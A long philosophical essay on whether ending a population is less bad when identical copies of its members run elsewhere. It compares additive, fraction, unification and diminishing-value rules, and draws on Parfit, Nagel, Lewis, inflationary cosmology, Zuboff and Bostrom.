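# Measure and moral weight: is it less bad to end a population whose members also run elsewhere?

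## Instances, measure and four ways of counting them

Population ethics compares outcomes in which different numbers of people live. It usually assumes that each person has one life in one place. That assumption fails if the same mind can run many times. A mind might run on many computers, in distant regions of an infinite universe where chance has assembled the same brain again, or in many branches of the quantum state, if the physicists who think every branch is real are right. Since the 1970s, philosophers, physicists and writers on internet forums have argued over whether an experience matters more when it occurs in more of reality. The answer matters to the ethics of killing, because ending a population might be less bad if its members also run elsewhere.

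Suppose a company simulates a town on 1,000 machines. Assume the residents are conscious and have good lives. All the machines started from the same data and run the same deterministic program, so each resident thinks the same thoughts at the same time on every machine. The simulation is due to cover eighty years of the town's time and has reached year forty. An operator in one building is about to switch off the 10 machines there. The residents on them will feel nothing, and the other 990 machines will keep running. How bad is it to switch off the 10?

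An *instance* is one machine's run of a resident's mind, so every resident has 1,000. The instances are *exact copies*, meaning that they go through the same mental states with the same inputs and none affects any other. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, singled out such copies, which stay alike only because they are deterministic and nothing has made them differ. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, gives the strict conditions that emulated humans would have to meet. Each emulation must run in isolation from the outside world, and every run must take its random numbers from the same list, drawn up beforehand. The *local population* consists of the instances that an act would end, here the ones in the operator's building.

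*Measure* is a non-negative, additive quantity for how much of reality carries an experience. The simplest measure counts instances, giving 1,000 for each resident and 10 in the building. In quantum mechanics, the usual candidate is branch weight, the squared amplitude of a branch of the quantum state, which equals the probability standard quantum theory assigns to that branch's outcome. A description-length measure, from the theory of computation, halves an experience's weight for each extra bit a computer program needs to pick it out.

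*Runtime* is the subjective time a being lives through, summed over all its instances. For each resident, it will total 80,000 years if the operator leaves the switches alone.

### Four rules for the loss

Let M be a being's total measure and m the part that an act ends. To put the rules on one scale, let the remaining future of a being with a single instance be worth 1. The rules all agree about that being, but they differ once it has a second instance. They cover only the good future that the residents lose, not whether killing also violates a right.

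On the additive view, the loss is m. As Kent puts it, if one run of a life has value V, then N runs have value N × V. Ending ten runs therefore removes ten times as much value as ending one. On the fraction view, a being's future is worth 1 no matter how many instances it has, and each instance holds its share of that value, so the loss is m/M.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) gave the name Unification to the idea that two brains in exactly the same state have only one experience between them. He calls the opposite idea Duplication and defends it, partly because torture seems no less wrong when the victim has a double in a distant galaxy. If Unification is true, switching off m of the M machines removes no experience while at least one still runs, so the loss is 0 if m < M and 1 if m = M. Kent describes a view that gives the same numbers without assuming Unification. On this view,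 which he calls replication futility, running a life a second time adds no value. He points out that someone could hold it while granting that the second run is a distinct life with its own experiences.

The remaining view is the diminishing view, on which each exact copy adds something, but less than the copy before. The loss is then f(M) − f(M − m), where f is a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root.

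| Rule | Loss | 10 machines end, 990 run on | 10 machines end, none elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | m | 10 | 10 |
| Fraction | m/M | 0.01 | 1 |
| Unification | 0 unless m = M, then 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diminishing (square root) | √M − √(M − m) | about 0.16 | about 3.16 |

Having 990 machines in other buildings doesn't change the additive figure, but it lowers the fraction figure by a factor of 100 and the square-root figure by a factor of about 20.

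The square root is only one possible curve, and others can give very different answers, so saying only that copies have diminishing value tells us little about how bad the operator's act is. The newest worked-out view of this kind, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), describes a landscape of possible experiences with similar ones close together. The value of each region rises almost in a straight line until very similar experiences there become numerous, then flattens towards a ceiling. The function K(1 − e^(−M/K)), where K is the ceiling, roughly shows what such a curve implies for the town. With K at 10,000, losing 10 machines out of 1,000 reduces total value by about 9.05, close to the additive 10. With K at 100, the reduction is about 0.0005, which is practically the same result as Unification gives.

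The standard reason for valuing an eleventh orange less than the first is that people tire of oranges. Kent recognizes that this reason for diminishing value doesn't carry over to copies, because nobody outside meets them and no copy remembers the others, so nobody gets bored. He still finds it hard to believe that creating a billion identical emulations of one woman would be as good as creating emulations of a billion different people. If someone promised him an extra year of life, he says, he would be nearly indifferent to learning that the year would run many times over. He also suspects that fairness plays a part, since the billion runs could have gone to other people. That concern doesn't apply in the town, where nobody else is waiting for the machines.

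Under the fraction rule, the total loss depends on whether the staff switch the machines off all at once or in stages. Ending all 1,000 at once is a loss of exactly 1. If the staff switch them off ten at a time and work out each share from the machines still running, the losses are 10/1,000, then 10/990, and so on to 10/10, which add up to about 5.19. Holding M at its original value removes the discrepancy, but it turns the rule into the additive view with every instance counted as a thousandth. The staff would also need to know the original total, including machines that stopped long ago.

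All of this assumes that instances come in definite numbers. Kent asks whether one computer could also be counted as several running in parallel, if one imagines each of its wires split lengthwise. The forum essay *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* sets out the stronger position that the number of physical copies is not well defined and therefore can't matter. This problem affects some rules more than others. If every machine counts as two, the additive loss doubles from 10 to 20, while the fraction becomes 20/2,000, which is still 0.01. But the fraction stays the same only if the recount treats all the machines alike. If the operator's ten have thicker wires than the rest, and thickness counts, their share rises too.

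Small differences between copies cause a different problem, mostly for Unification. Suppose a glitch slightly changes the shade of one pixel in one resident's visual field for a second. Strictly, that machine now carries an experience that no other machine carries, so under Unification it counts in full for as long as the difference lasts. Kent thinks this can't be right as a matter of value. If an exact second copy adds no value, he argues, then a second copy with a brief, trivial glitch adds very little at most, because the value of lives shouldn't jump when the lives themselves barely change. Anyone who accepts this can't just count distinct experiences and has to say how similar two lives must be before the second one loses its value. Kent offers no measure of similarity and warns against applying one to living people.

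### Little measure here, or much measure elsewhere

Someone might think ending the local population is not so bad because the local instances carry little measure, or because the residents have a great deal of measure elsewhere. People often confuse these two claims, but on the additive view only low local measure reduces the loss.

If we simply count instances, it's hard to see how one could have low measure, since it either runs or doesn't. Bostrom suggests how it could by considering a computer with unreliable parts that runs the whole program correctly by luck. Any exact degree of unreliability at which experience vanishes seems arbitrary, so he suggests that the quantity of experience falls off gradually and that such a machine might produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind. The subject wouldn't notice the difference. A pain that drops from 1 unit to 0.3 feels just as intense, and there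 is less of it only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

If the operator's ten machines are so unreliable that each has a measure of 0.01, the local measure is 0.1. On the additive view, the loss depends only on what is in the building, so it is also 0.1, whether 990 sound machines run in other buildings or none do. With ten sound machines, the loss was 10 in both situations.

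On the fraction view, by contrast, the loss depends only on the share of a being's total measure that the act ends, however small that total is. If the ten feeble machines are the only ones anywhere, then m and M are both 0.1 and the loss is 1, the same as for ten sound machines with no others. If the 990 sound machines also exist, M rises to 990.1 and the loss from the same act falls to 0.1/990.1, or about 0.0001.

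The two claims are easy to confuse because for some measures both are true. Branch weights add up to 1 across all branches, so a being with a weight of 0.99 in other branches can have at most 0.01 in this one. Someone who says "she mostly lives elsewhere, so her death here matters little" will therefore get a small number from the additive view. But that number is small because of the 0.01, and it would be just as small if the other branches were empty. Machines have no such fixed total. Building 990 more of them takes nothing away from the ten in the operator's building, so an argument that works for branches can fail for computers.

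### A share of measure or a share of runtime

The fraction view has two versions, which look alike in the simple case. The first uses a share of measure, dividing the number of instances the act ends by the number running. For the town, that is 10 out of 1,000, or 1 per cent. The second uses a share of runtime, dividing the years of life the act removes by either all the years planned or only those still to come. The operator removes forty years from each of ten instances, or 400 years in all. That is 0.5 per cent of the 80,000 years planned and 1 per cent of the 40,000 still to come.

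The version that counts whole lives can be read as an average, with each resident's mean lifespan across all instances falling from 80 years to 79.6. *For The People Who Are Still Alive*, an essay about a universe so large that everyone exists many times, uses this idea to argue that killing someone who already exists in your region only lowers their average lifespan; it doesn't return them to the rest of the universe. The essay doesn't treat the small size of the change as permission to kill. It concludes that each region is responsible for giving a happy future to the people who already live there.

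The versions give different answers when the machines elsewhere have a different future from the local ones. Say the company running the other 990 will go bankrupt in a year, while the operator's ten have funding for the full forty. The local share of measure today is still 1 per cent. The ten machines have 400 years of runtime left between them and the rest have 990, so the local share of remaining runtime is 400/1,390, or about 29 per cent. One could also recalculate the share of measure at each point in the town's calendar. The ten machines carry 1 per cent of the town's experience for the coming year and all of it for the following thirty-nine, so switching them off loses 39.01 of the forty remaining years, or 97.5 per cent. Unification gives almost the same answer, 39 years out of forty. On any of these views, copies elsewhere make switching off the local machines less bad only for as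 long as those copies keep running.

*What if exact copies don't matter but future experiences still do?* applies shares to the smallest unit, the *observer-moment*, which is a brief stretch of experience considered apart from the life it belongs to. The essay proposes that all exact copies of an observer-moment add up to one constant value, but that an act can change the distribution of experiences that come next. If ten of the 1,000 machines gave the residents a day of misery, one in a hundred of their continuations would be bad, and doubling the entire world would not change that fraction. The proposal is harder to apply to switching the machines off, because a stopped instance has no next experience to include in the distribution. If only the continuations that actually occur count, the shutdown does no harm, because the other 990 machines supply the same next moment as before. The bad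 share is 1 per cent only if we count the missing continuations as bad.

### Whose clock?

Runtime is subjective time by definition, but it is not obvious what subjective time is, or that welfare tracks it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists the choice between objective and subjectively experienced duration among its open problems. The choice makes no difference for 1,000 identical machines running in step, because the local population has the same share whether time is measured by the wall clock, the processor's step count or the residents' own calendar.

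If one of the ten machines gets a processor a hundred times as fast, it will run the town's remaining forty years in about 146 days. Switching it off then removes about 146 days by the wall clock, compared with forty years for the machine next to it. By the residents' calendar, switching off either machine removes forty years. Counting processor steps also gives the same loss for both, as long as they execute the same instructions. But a chip that needs two instructions where another needs one would double the count without changing the town, so a step count partly measures the hardware.

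If all ten local machines are fast, the gap shows up in the shares. The ten hold 1 per cent of the remaining subjective time but only about 0.01 per cent of the remaining clock time. And if they don't stop when the program reaches year eighty but run on for forty years by the wall clock, each will fit in 4,000 years of town life. The local share of the remaining clock time is then back at 1 per cent, and the local share of subjective time is just over half. (Most of those extra years would have no copy anywhere, so Unification would also count them in full.)

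Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, favor counting subjective time. Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people, perhaps millions. If one of them experiences thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, those subjective years seem to them the right measure of what it gains from living longer, though they don't argue for this at any length.

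Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, presents and then attacks a thought experiment that persuades many people that clock time is irrelevant to how good a life's experiences are. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman called Simone, from birth on. After her death, other people use the recordings to simulate her whole life, in under an hour on one run and over decades on another. Each run performs the same computation and feels the same from the inside. It seems to follow that each simulated Simone has an equally good life so far as her experiences go, however long the run takes.

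The weak spot, according to Mogensen, is the idea that the runs are indistinguishable. Comparing two experiences of different lengths requires deciding which moment of one goes with which moment of the other. If the moments are paired by clock time, the runs differ wildly, since the fast Simone has died of old age while the slow one is still an infant. Pairing them by stage of life makes the runs match, but it already assumes that subjective time is what counts. Accepting any pairing that works doesn't help either. Suppose a mind with almost no memory feels one unvarying pain for a second, and another feels the same pain for two seconds. If each time t in the first is paired with 2t in the second, no moment differs from its partner, yet two seconds of pain are still worse than one.

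Mogensen also rejects the appeal to identical computation. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, is a sequence of configurations, and the model doesn't represent how long each one lasts. Mogensen regards that as a gap that any full account of experience would have to fill, and sees no reason to infer that elapsed time is irrelevant. He also doubts that felt duration could matter once someone explains what it is. One possible explanation is that time seems slow when thoughts run faster than outside events, but quick thoughts alongside a pain don't by themselves make it worse. Another is that time seems slow when the mind takes in more separate frames of experience per second, but frames can't sensibly be counted in a mind whose experience is continuous.

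These are objections to an argument for subjective time, and they don't amount to a case for clock time. Mogensen finds clock time more plausible than it looks at first, and gives some credence to the view that neither kind of duration matters in itself. But measuring the town's good by the clock has an awkward consequence, because it would make a processor upgrade almost as bad as the switch. If the goodness of a stretch of life is proportional to its length by the clock, other things being equal, then making the processors a hundred times faster destroys 99 per cent of the good that the residents had left, even though every resident still lives through every remaining day.

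## Dying here while a duplicate lives on, 1970 to 2006

All four rules for the operator's act measure loss by the good future the residents would have had. Thomas Nagel gave the best-known modern defense of this view in his essay "Death" (1970). He was answering Epicurus's puzzle of how being dead could be bad for anyone, since the dead feel nothing. Nagel's answer, now known as the deprivation account, is that death is bad for the person who dies because of the life they would otherwise have had. Keats died in his twenties and Tolstoy at 82. Both will be dead forever, but Keats missed decades of life that Tolstoy had, which is why only Keats's death seems tragic.

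The account compares two courses that one person's life might take. To apply it to someone with a duplicate, we first have to decide whether the duplicate's future belongs to the person who dies. If it does, they may lose very little by dying, but if it belongs to somebody else, they lose as much as they would have without a duplicate.

### The replica on Mars

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this question about identity matters less than people think. In his view, what we have reason to care about in our own futures is a psychological relation. Two people are *connected* when direct links hold between them, such as a memory of an experience, or an intention and the act that carries it out. The connection is strong when there are at least half as many links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Two people are *continuous* when overlapping chains of strong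 connection join them. Parfit thought the relation matters whatever causes these links, even if the cause is a machine.

In Parfit's story, a scanner on Earth records a traveler's body and brain, destroys them, and sends the blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a Replica. Parfit holds that this is about as good as ordinary survival. In a second version, a new scanner leaves the traveler alive on Earth but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He talks over an intercom to his Replica, who promises to love his wife, help bring up the children and finish his book. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, because the man on Earth is on a short side track while the main line continues on Mars. Parfit concludes that the man's relation to the Replica still contains almost everything that matters in survival.

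The difficulty is that the two lives overlap. Parfit's first answer draws on real sleeping pills that erase the memory of the last stretch before sleep, which can be half an hour. The person who wakes up continues the life as it was before that half hour, much as the Replica continues the traveler's life as it was when he pressed the button. Parfit's second answer is an imaginary physics exam, in which a man splits his mind into two streams for ten minutes and neither stream is aware of the other's thoughts. If one person could have two such streams, the fact that the man on Earth can't feel what happens on Mars doesn't show that he has lost what matters.

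Parfit admits this is one of the cases where his view is hardest to believe, and he limits it to short overlaps. If the Replica had been made forty years earlier and had lived his own life since, the old man's death on Earth would be better than ordinary death but not nearly as good as ordinary survival.

The obvious reply comes from the deprivation account. With a sound heart, the man on Earth would have lived for decades more, and so would the Replica. The Replica's life goes on in either case, so it can't replace the years the man loses. Someone could accept this and still agree with much of what Parfit says. Parfit compares the Branch-Line Case with ordinary survival, where one life continues, while the deprivation account compares it with what would have happened if the scanner had worked properly, where two lives continue. Dying on the branch line could therefore be about as good as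 ordinary survival and still deprive the man of forty years.

Parfit reports Nagel's view that a person is essentially a brain and that the survival of that brain is what fundamentally matters. On that view, the man on Earth is simply dying, and someone else will have his memories.

Other accounts make the badness of death depend on degrees of connection. Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, examines one of them, Jeff McMahan's theory of time-relative interests. Roughly, future years count for less if the person who dies would have been only weakly connected to the self living them. This doesn't help much with the branch line, because the traveler would have been strongly connected to himself in the following years, but it complicates adding up losses across a population. As Thomas points out, population ethics usually works with lifetime welfare, meaning how good a whole life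 is for the person who lives it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that degrees of connection matter more than identity.

Rights-based accounts of killing object to it for a reason that doesn't depend on how much is lost. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), treated rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a greater total good. If a technician shoots the man on Earth, the Replica's survival is no more of an excuse than an identical twin's would be. McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) holds that the wrongness of killing a person doesn't vary with how much future the victim loses. Anyone who agrees will think the operator's arithmetic leaves out the main objection to switching off the town. Rights also make consent important, so a traveler who steps into the scanner knowing the risk is in a different position from one who is pushed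 in.

But a theory of rights still has to specify who holds them. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a *person-type*, such as Mary Smith, of which every replica of her is one token. If the type held the right to life, ending one token while others lived would kill nobody. The usual theories give rights to individuals who can each be harmed, which suggests instead that each token holds the right and that the operator is about to kill every resident in the building. The operator also can't ask only the ten local instances of a resident to consent to the shutdown without making them differ from the other copies, because the question would be a new input.

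If the faulty scanner damaged the heart of everyone in a city, and Mars had a complete set of Replicas, the Replicas' marriages, friendships, language and half-written books would carry on. The streets, archives and river would stay on Earth, along with any project that depended on them, such as cleaning up the river. If Parfit is right about each traveler, nobody in the city would have much reason to mind dying for their own sake. But only one living city would remain instead of two. Parfit's argument is about what a person should want for their own future, so someone could accept all of it and still think that the world had lost a city's worth of good life.

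The simulated town differs from this city because nobody built the other 990 machines by scanning the local ten. Their nearest common source is the data they all started from forty years ago. In Parfit's example forty years was too long, but there the two men had lived different lives. The town's instances have never differed, so each resident elsewhere has every memory that the local one has, up to the last second. But there is no causal link between them, since nothing that happens on the ten machines affects what the residents on the 990 remember. Parfit allowed any cause, even an unreliable one, but that does not go as far as allowing no causal link. The Branch-Line Case therefore gives the residents less reassurance than it gives the traveler.

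### Every possible life

A more sweeping argument starts from the claim, which David Lewis accepted, that someone, somewhere, lives every possible life whatever we do. According to his modal realism, all possible worlds are equally real, and "actual" only picks out the speaker's world, as "here" picks out the speaker's place.

Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, objected that we ordinarily think the difference in actuality between Henry Kissinger and the Wizard of Oz is more than a difference in how they are related to us. He thought our values show this too, since we may be moved by a fictional character's sorrows but don't think it is bad that evils happen in a merely possible world. If those worlds are as real as ours, an evil we refrain from bringing about here will happen in one of them anyway. Adams doubted that Lewis could then give an ethically satisfying account of why it would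 be wrong to bring it about.

In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis accepted that nobody can improve the whole collection of worlds, since it could not have been different, but he denied that our ordinary wants are about the whole collection. People want to survive, to look after those they love and to avoid causing suffering. If I tortured someone in this world, I would still be a torturer, even if another world already had one. The argument threatens only a very pure kind of utilitarian, who thinks morality means maximizing total good no matter where it occurs or who enjoys it. Lewis was willing to give up that kind of utilitarianism because he thought an ethics for our own world was universal enough.

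Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, finds this convincing for self-interest. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knows that another person will win if she doesn't, but still wants to win. It seems strange to him as a view about morality, though. It resembles the claim that we are responsible only for our own poor and not for poverty abroad, which is a substantive moral position that many people reject.

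Mark Heller revived Adams's objection in 2003 with a case about drowning children. Righty is drowning on Earth, and only Roz can save her. Lefty is drowning on a distant planet, and only Lisa can save him. The two women start in identical mental states, and each one's choice begins with the spin of an electron in her brain. Only spin up leads to a rescue. The laws of physics ensure that the two electrons have opposite spins, so exactly one child will live. Heller thinks Roz may have no clear duty to save Righty. He argues that modal realism puts every rescuer in Roz's position, because whenever a rescuer saves a child, someone just like them in another world lets one drown. He concludes that modal realism is false, since it is obviously wrong to walk past a drowning child.

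Cresswell answers that Heller has forgotten what talk of other worlds means in Lewis's theory. To say that something happens in another world is to say that it could have happened. "If I don't save her, my counterpart will" therefore means "if I don't save her, I could have", which is why we blame someone who walks by. If no counterpart saved the child, saving her would have been impossible and nobody would be at fault. He adds that duties can be defined by comparing the worlds open to an agent one at a time. Roz should save Righty because some world in which she does so is better than any in which she doesn't, and the comparison is the same whether other worlds are concrete places or abstract descriptions.

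Part of this disagreement is about whether metaphysics can change our duties. Cresswell thinks it bizarre that a theory of possibility should have moral consequences, whereas Kristie Miller holds that different metaphysical pictures, combined with an ethical theory, can make different actions right. But Cresswell concedes that the argument would have the moral consequences claimed for it if the other worlds were distant parts of the actual world.

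Machines in another building and duplicates in a remote galaxy are parts of the actual world, so his defense doesn't cover them. Restricting ethics to our own world, as Lewis does, doesn't help either, because our world contains both the local instances and the distant ones. But Heller's drowning case doesn't carry over to the town. It works because saving one child means losing another, whereas leaving the ten machines on doesn't cut anyone's power elsewhere. Without the linked electrons, Roz knows only that someone far away is saving a child or failing to, and that gives her no reason to leave Righty in the water.

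The appeal to all possible lives also proves too much when we apply it to a population. If it excused switching off ten machines because their residents live on in other worlds, it would equally excuse switching off all 1,000, so it can't explain why the remaining 990 should matter.

### An infinite universe

In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) argue from modern cosmology that we have duplicates in our own spacetime. First, quantum mechanics allows only finitely many distinct histories in a finite region over a finite time, because histories that are too similar interfere with each other and don't count as separate alternatives. Second, according to the theory of inflation, an early period of extremely fast expansion ended at different times in different places. In practically all versions of the theory, it never ends everywhere, and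 the region where we live is infinite as measured from inside. Third, infinitely many regions have the same finite set of possible histories and develop independently, so with probability 1 each possible history happens infinitely many times.

The conclusion depends on the physics being right. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* notes that Olum himself had said it is possible to contrive finite inflationary universes. If the physics holds, infinitely many planets have a history exactly like Earth's up to this moment. From here on, every future that physical law permits for Earth happens on some of them.

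Knobe and colleagues imagine a novelist deciding whether to work on his book or watch television. Whichever he does, infinitely many people exactly like him will work tonight and infinitely many will watch television. Knobe and colleagues say that whether this makes his choice matter less depends on what he cares about.

Many concerns are about oneself, and others are about a particular person. Discovering that the universe contains infinitely many duplicates of us undermines neither kind. A woman who wants to go jogging wants to do it herself, and it makes no difference to her that countless duplicates are already out on the road. A father who sees his daughter crying will run to comfort her, and he won't feel that this is pointless just because infinitely many identical girls are crying too. But the discovery does undermine concerns about totals. A donor who gives money to a bird charity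 to increase the number of goldfinches in the universe can't succeed, because the number is already infinite. Someone who wants to increase the total happiness in the universe has the same problem.

To preserve the spirit of utilitarianism, Knobe and colleagues draw on work by Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan on comparing infinite amounts of good. One result is that an act is right if it increases the total happiness of some finite group and affects nobody else. This is close to *separability*, the principle that the ranking of an act's outcomes should not depend on lives the act does not affect. For the town, this means that keeping the ten machines running is right as long as the residents' lives are good, whether there are 990 other machines, none or infinitely many.

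Where totals can't change, a single act can't change proportions either. "Half of all planets" has no clear meaning if there are infinitely many, so Knobe and colleagues define a frequency as the limit that the proportion inside a sphere approaches as the sphere grows. This frequency equals the quantum-mechanical probability. Suppose a sphere contains n planets like ours and k of them end in nuclear war. Preventing one war lowers the proportion from k/n to (k − 1)/n. The difference, 1/n, shrinks to zero as the sphere grows.

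The novelist's choice may still be evidence about the frequency. If he decides to work, most of his duplicates probably do too, so he should expect a higher frequency. Knobe and colleagues consider this in a note and reject it as a reason for acting, because he has no causal influence on the others. They state that they presuppose causal decision theory, on which only the effects of a choice count in its favor. Someone who rejects that theory could still treat frequencies as a guide to action.

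A later forum essay, *Caring about possible people in far Worlds*, gives a different argument against proportions. It argues that if all possible people exist, our decisions can change only how much "reality-fluid", or measure, different worlds receive, and that this is always a ratio. The same world might have a 5 per cent share relative to one earlier world and a 25 per cent share relative to another. The essay concludes that a ratio can't be what matters morally, because what matters morally is an absolute amount. One commenter replied that weight is also relative to a unit, and that we only need the conversion factor. The essay's author answered that worlds with unconnected histories have no conversion factor unless someone stipulates one. The author took the argument as a reason to doubt that the many worlds exist, but another commenter objected that our preferences have no bearing on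 what the universe contains.

A ratio can sometimes matter. If asteroids are about to hit 1 per cent of a set of identical planets, a woman who can't tell which of them she is on has a 1 per cent chance of being hit, and good reason to wish the figure were lower. But the operator knows which machines the switch controls, and the residents on those machines will certainly stop.

The fraction view has implausible implications in this universe. If M is infinite and m is finite, m/M is zero, so ending every life on Earth would be no loss. The same would be true of every murder ever committed, since the victims had infinitely many duplicates. Bostrom made a similar argument against Unification. Defenders of the fraction view need a measure whose total is finite, such as the branch weights from debates about "quantum suicide", where someone expects to survive only in the branches where a deadly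 device fails.

Knobe and colleagues also consider the end of our civilization. If people care about it because they value the particular people and institutions on Earth, the duplicates should make no difference. Some may instead care because they mistakenly think that without us the universe would contain nothing like humanity. They suspect that most people's concern mixes the two, and they leave open how much of it should remain.

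Culture depends most on that second kind of concern. If Earth is destroyed, its languages and music still exist elsewhere, as the town's songs would on the other machines. Their history here ends, including any songs that people here would have written next, although a duplicate somewhere writes those too. Knobe and colleagues suggest that an art collector who prizes a painting as the only one of its kind could settle for its being the only one within 10^100 parsecs. Someone who loves a language could likewise settle for its being unique within that distance.

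Whether a duplicate's success fulfils a project depends on the project's aim. If the universe is infinite, a mathematician who only wants someone to prove a theorem already has her wish. If she wants to prove it herself, or wants her students to be able to use it, a proof in another galaxy doesn't help. Most projects that hold a society together are of this second kind, because they concern particular children, patients or rivers. When the whole population dies, a project can lose both its author and the people it was meant to benefit, and neither loss is smaller because the same project succeeds elsewhere.

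Whether a duplicate can preserve what matters in a relationship depends largely on whether people love a type or a token. Williams thought that loving Mary Smith as a type would be like loving an opera, where a poor local performance is better than none. He warned that much of what we call loving a person would break down if we loved people this way. For someone who loves the individual, a distant duplicate is no replacement, so when a single person dies, the bereaved still suffer that loss. When a whole population dies at once, nobody is left to grieve. This removes one harm, but it would do so whether or not duplicates existed, and it doesn't make killing a whole town better than killing half of it.

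## One experience or several when a mind runs twice, 1978 to 2006

In *One Self* (1990), the philosopher Arnold Zuboff denies that if Earth had an exact duplicate in another galaxy, there would be two of every headache, though it seems obvious that there would be. He had already denied this in a 1978 paper. His main argument dates from 1961. Late that summer, he and a friend discussed an Arthur C. Clarke story about the endless duplicates in an infinite universe. In early autumn, the friend mentioned an attempt by Soviet scientists to exchange the brains of dogs, and Zuboff thought of the argument while trying to picture it.

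### Swapping brains a quarter at a time

In Zuboff's thought experiment, a scientist steals a person's brain and lays it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other end. Electrodes feed both brains the signals the original would have received if it had stayed in its head, so neither subject notices anything odd. The scientist then swaps a quarter of one brain for the matching quarter of the other, so fast that the swap doesn't affect either brain's activity. Surely this doesn't move either subject to the other end of the table. The same goes for the other three quarters, so after four swaps both subjects should be where they started.

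But all the matter from the left end is now on the right, and vice versa. If the scientist had simply swapped the two brains whole, we would have said that the subjects had changed places too. The two procedures differ only in how they reach the same arrangement. Zuboff finds it very implausible that this difference could determine which subject is where. He concludes that there was only ever one subject, with one experience that occurred in both brains.

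Zuboff compares an experience to a novel. Two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* in a bookshop are still one novel, with one Huck. If someone cuts both copies down the spine and swaps the halves, as Zuboff has done in front of audiences, the novel stays the same. If one copy burns, the shop still has the novel.

Zuboff applies this to the end of a local population. He asks his readers to imagine that a meteorite is about to wipe out all life around them while they are in the middle of a sentence. If the same experience of reading goes on anywhere else in the universe, he says, they continue. The continuation could even happen billions of years earlier or later, because nobody would feel the gap. On this view, if the company had already run the simulated town's full eighty years once, it could switch off all 1,000 machines in year forty and the world would lose no experience.

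Bostrom replies that the number of experiences is a separate question from who has them. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share a single one. Under Duplication, there are two experiences at every stage of the operation, one for each lump of brain matter. The number is the same whether we say that the brains have traded places or that they have stayed put and traded their matter.

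One of Zuboff's own comparisons supports this reply. He says we ordinarily think of the two subjects as like two ashtrays of the same design on a coffee table. If someone swapped the ashtrays' parts, a quarter of each at a time, we might lose track of which ashtray was originally on the left, but we wouldn't conclude that there had only ever been one. So the swapping alone doesn't show that experiences are like novels.

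Zuboff has a second argument, from probability. On the ordinary view, a person could have come only from one particular sperm cell out of about 200 million, and each ancestor's birth required the same kind of luck. Someone who finds a thousand coins on the floor, all showing heads, should suspect that they are two-headed, since fair coins would all land heads only once in 2^1000 tries. Zuboff thinks we should likewise prefer a theory on which our own existence was no fluke. He arrives at universalism, the theory that all conscious beings are the same person. He still defends it in a new book, *Finding Myself*, the subject of a podcast interview with Elwood (2026), *Is your existence improbable?*.

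One objection is that somebody would have been born whichever sperm cell won, and would have been just as amazed. Even if the argument works, it is about persons rather than experiences, and a single universal person could still have two headaches. Universalism doesn't excuse the operator either, because Zuboff concludes that self-interest should extend to every conscious organism, which would give the operator a selfish reason to leave the town running.

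*Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States* (2020) rejects Zuboff's starting point, arguing that conscious states cannot be copied. If that is right, neither Unification nor Duplication describes anything that could happen.

### Three arguments for Duplication

A physicalist might say that once we know two brains are in the same state, whether we count one experience or two is only a matter of words. Bostrom answers that the choice has consequences for ethics and for evidence, and that these consequences give the question part of its content.

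Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. Under Unification, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, has no objection to making it. Under Duplication, making it causes a second agony. Bostrom considers it farfetched that a double somewhere else could make torture any less wrong, and counts this in favor of Duplication. One commenter on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* quotes the claim about torture but doesn't find it at all obvious, because the commenter regards two synchronized copies as one individual in two places. The only extra harm the commenter sees is a greater risk that the copies will diverge.

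Bostrom uses a moral judgment about copies as evidence that there are two experiences, so it would be circular to then cite the two experiences as proof that copies matter morally.

In his second argument, Bostrom assumes an infinite universe, where chance assembles a brain in every possible state somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, each possible experience would exist exactly once, so we couldn't add a pain to the world by burning someone's hand or remove one with an anesthetic. Any ethics concerned with how our acts change what people experience would be void. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can still influence what experiences there are, which requires Duplication.

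Duplication doesn't give us a total that we can raise or lower, though, because the number of pains is infinite either way. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, points out that infinitely many good and bad effects undermine any decision theory that sums all the consequences of an act. Under Duplication, the pain in the burned hand is at least a further pain, so we can compare the world that has it with the world that doesn't. To rank them, the additive view also needs a principle such as separability.

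The third argument is about how anyone could learn anything in such a universe. Physicists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the Big Bang, at about 2.7 K. If every possible human experience occurs somewhere, some deceived observers will read 3.1 K even if 2.7 K is correct. We can still trust our own reading if the observers who get it right vastly outnumber the rest. Suppose one observer in a million gets the wrong one of these two readings, and we initially think the two temperatures equally likely. A reading of 2.7 K then makes us 99.9999 per cent sure that it is correct.

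Under Unification, we couldn't count observers in this way. A billion brains in exactly the same state would have one experience between them, as many as a single deluded brain. Bostrom presumes that there are as many fully specific ways of experiencing a reading of 3.1 K as of 2.7 K. The two readings would then be equally common among experiences whichever temperature was right, and our own reading would leave our credence in each temperature at 50 per cent. He adds in a note that it wouldn't help if there were more ways of experiencing a reading of 2.7 K, because there would be just as many of them if the true temperature were 3.1 K.

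A defender of Unification could try to preserve the evidence by weighting each experience by the number of brains that produce it. But this weight is the same thing as measure, so the only remaining dispute would be whether it matters morally. Bostrom grants that there may be ways to block Unification's unwelcome implications, but expects them to be less natural than accepting that there are two experiences.

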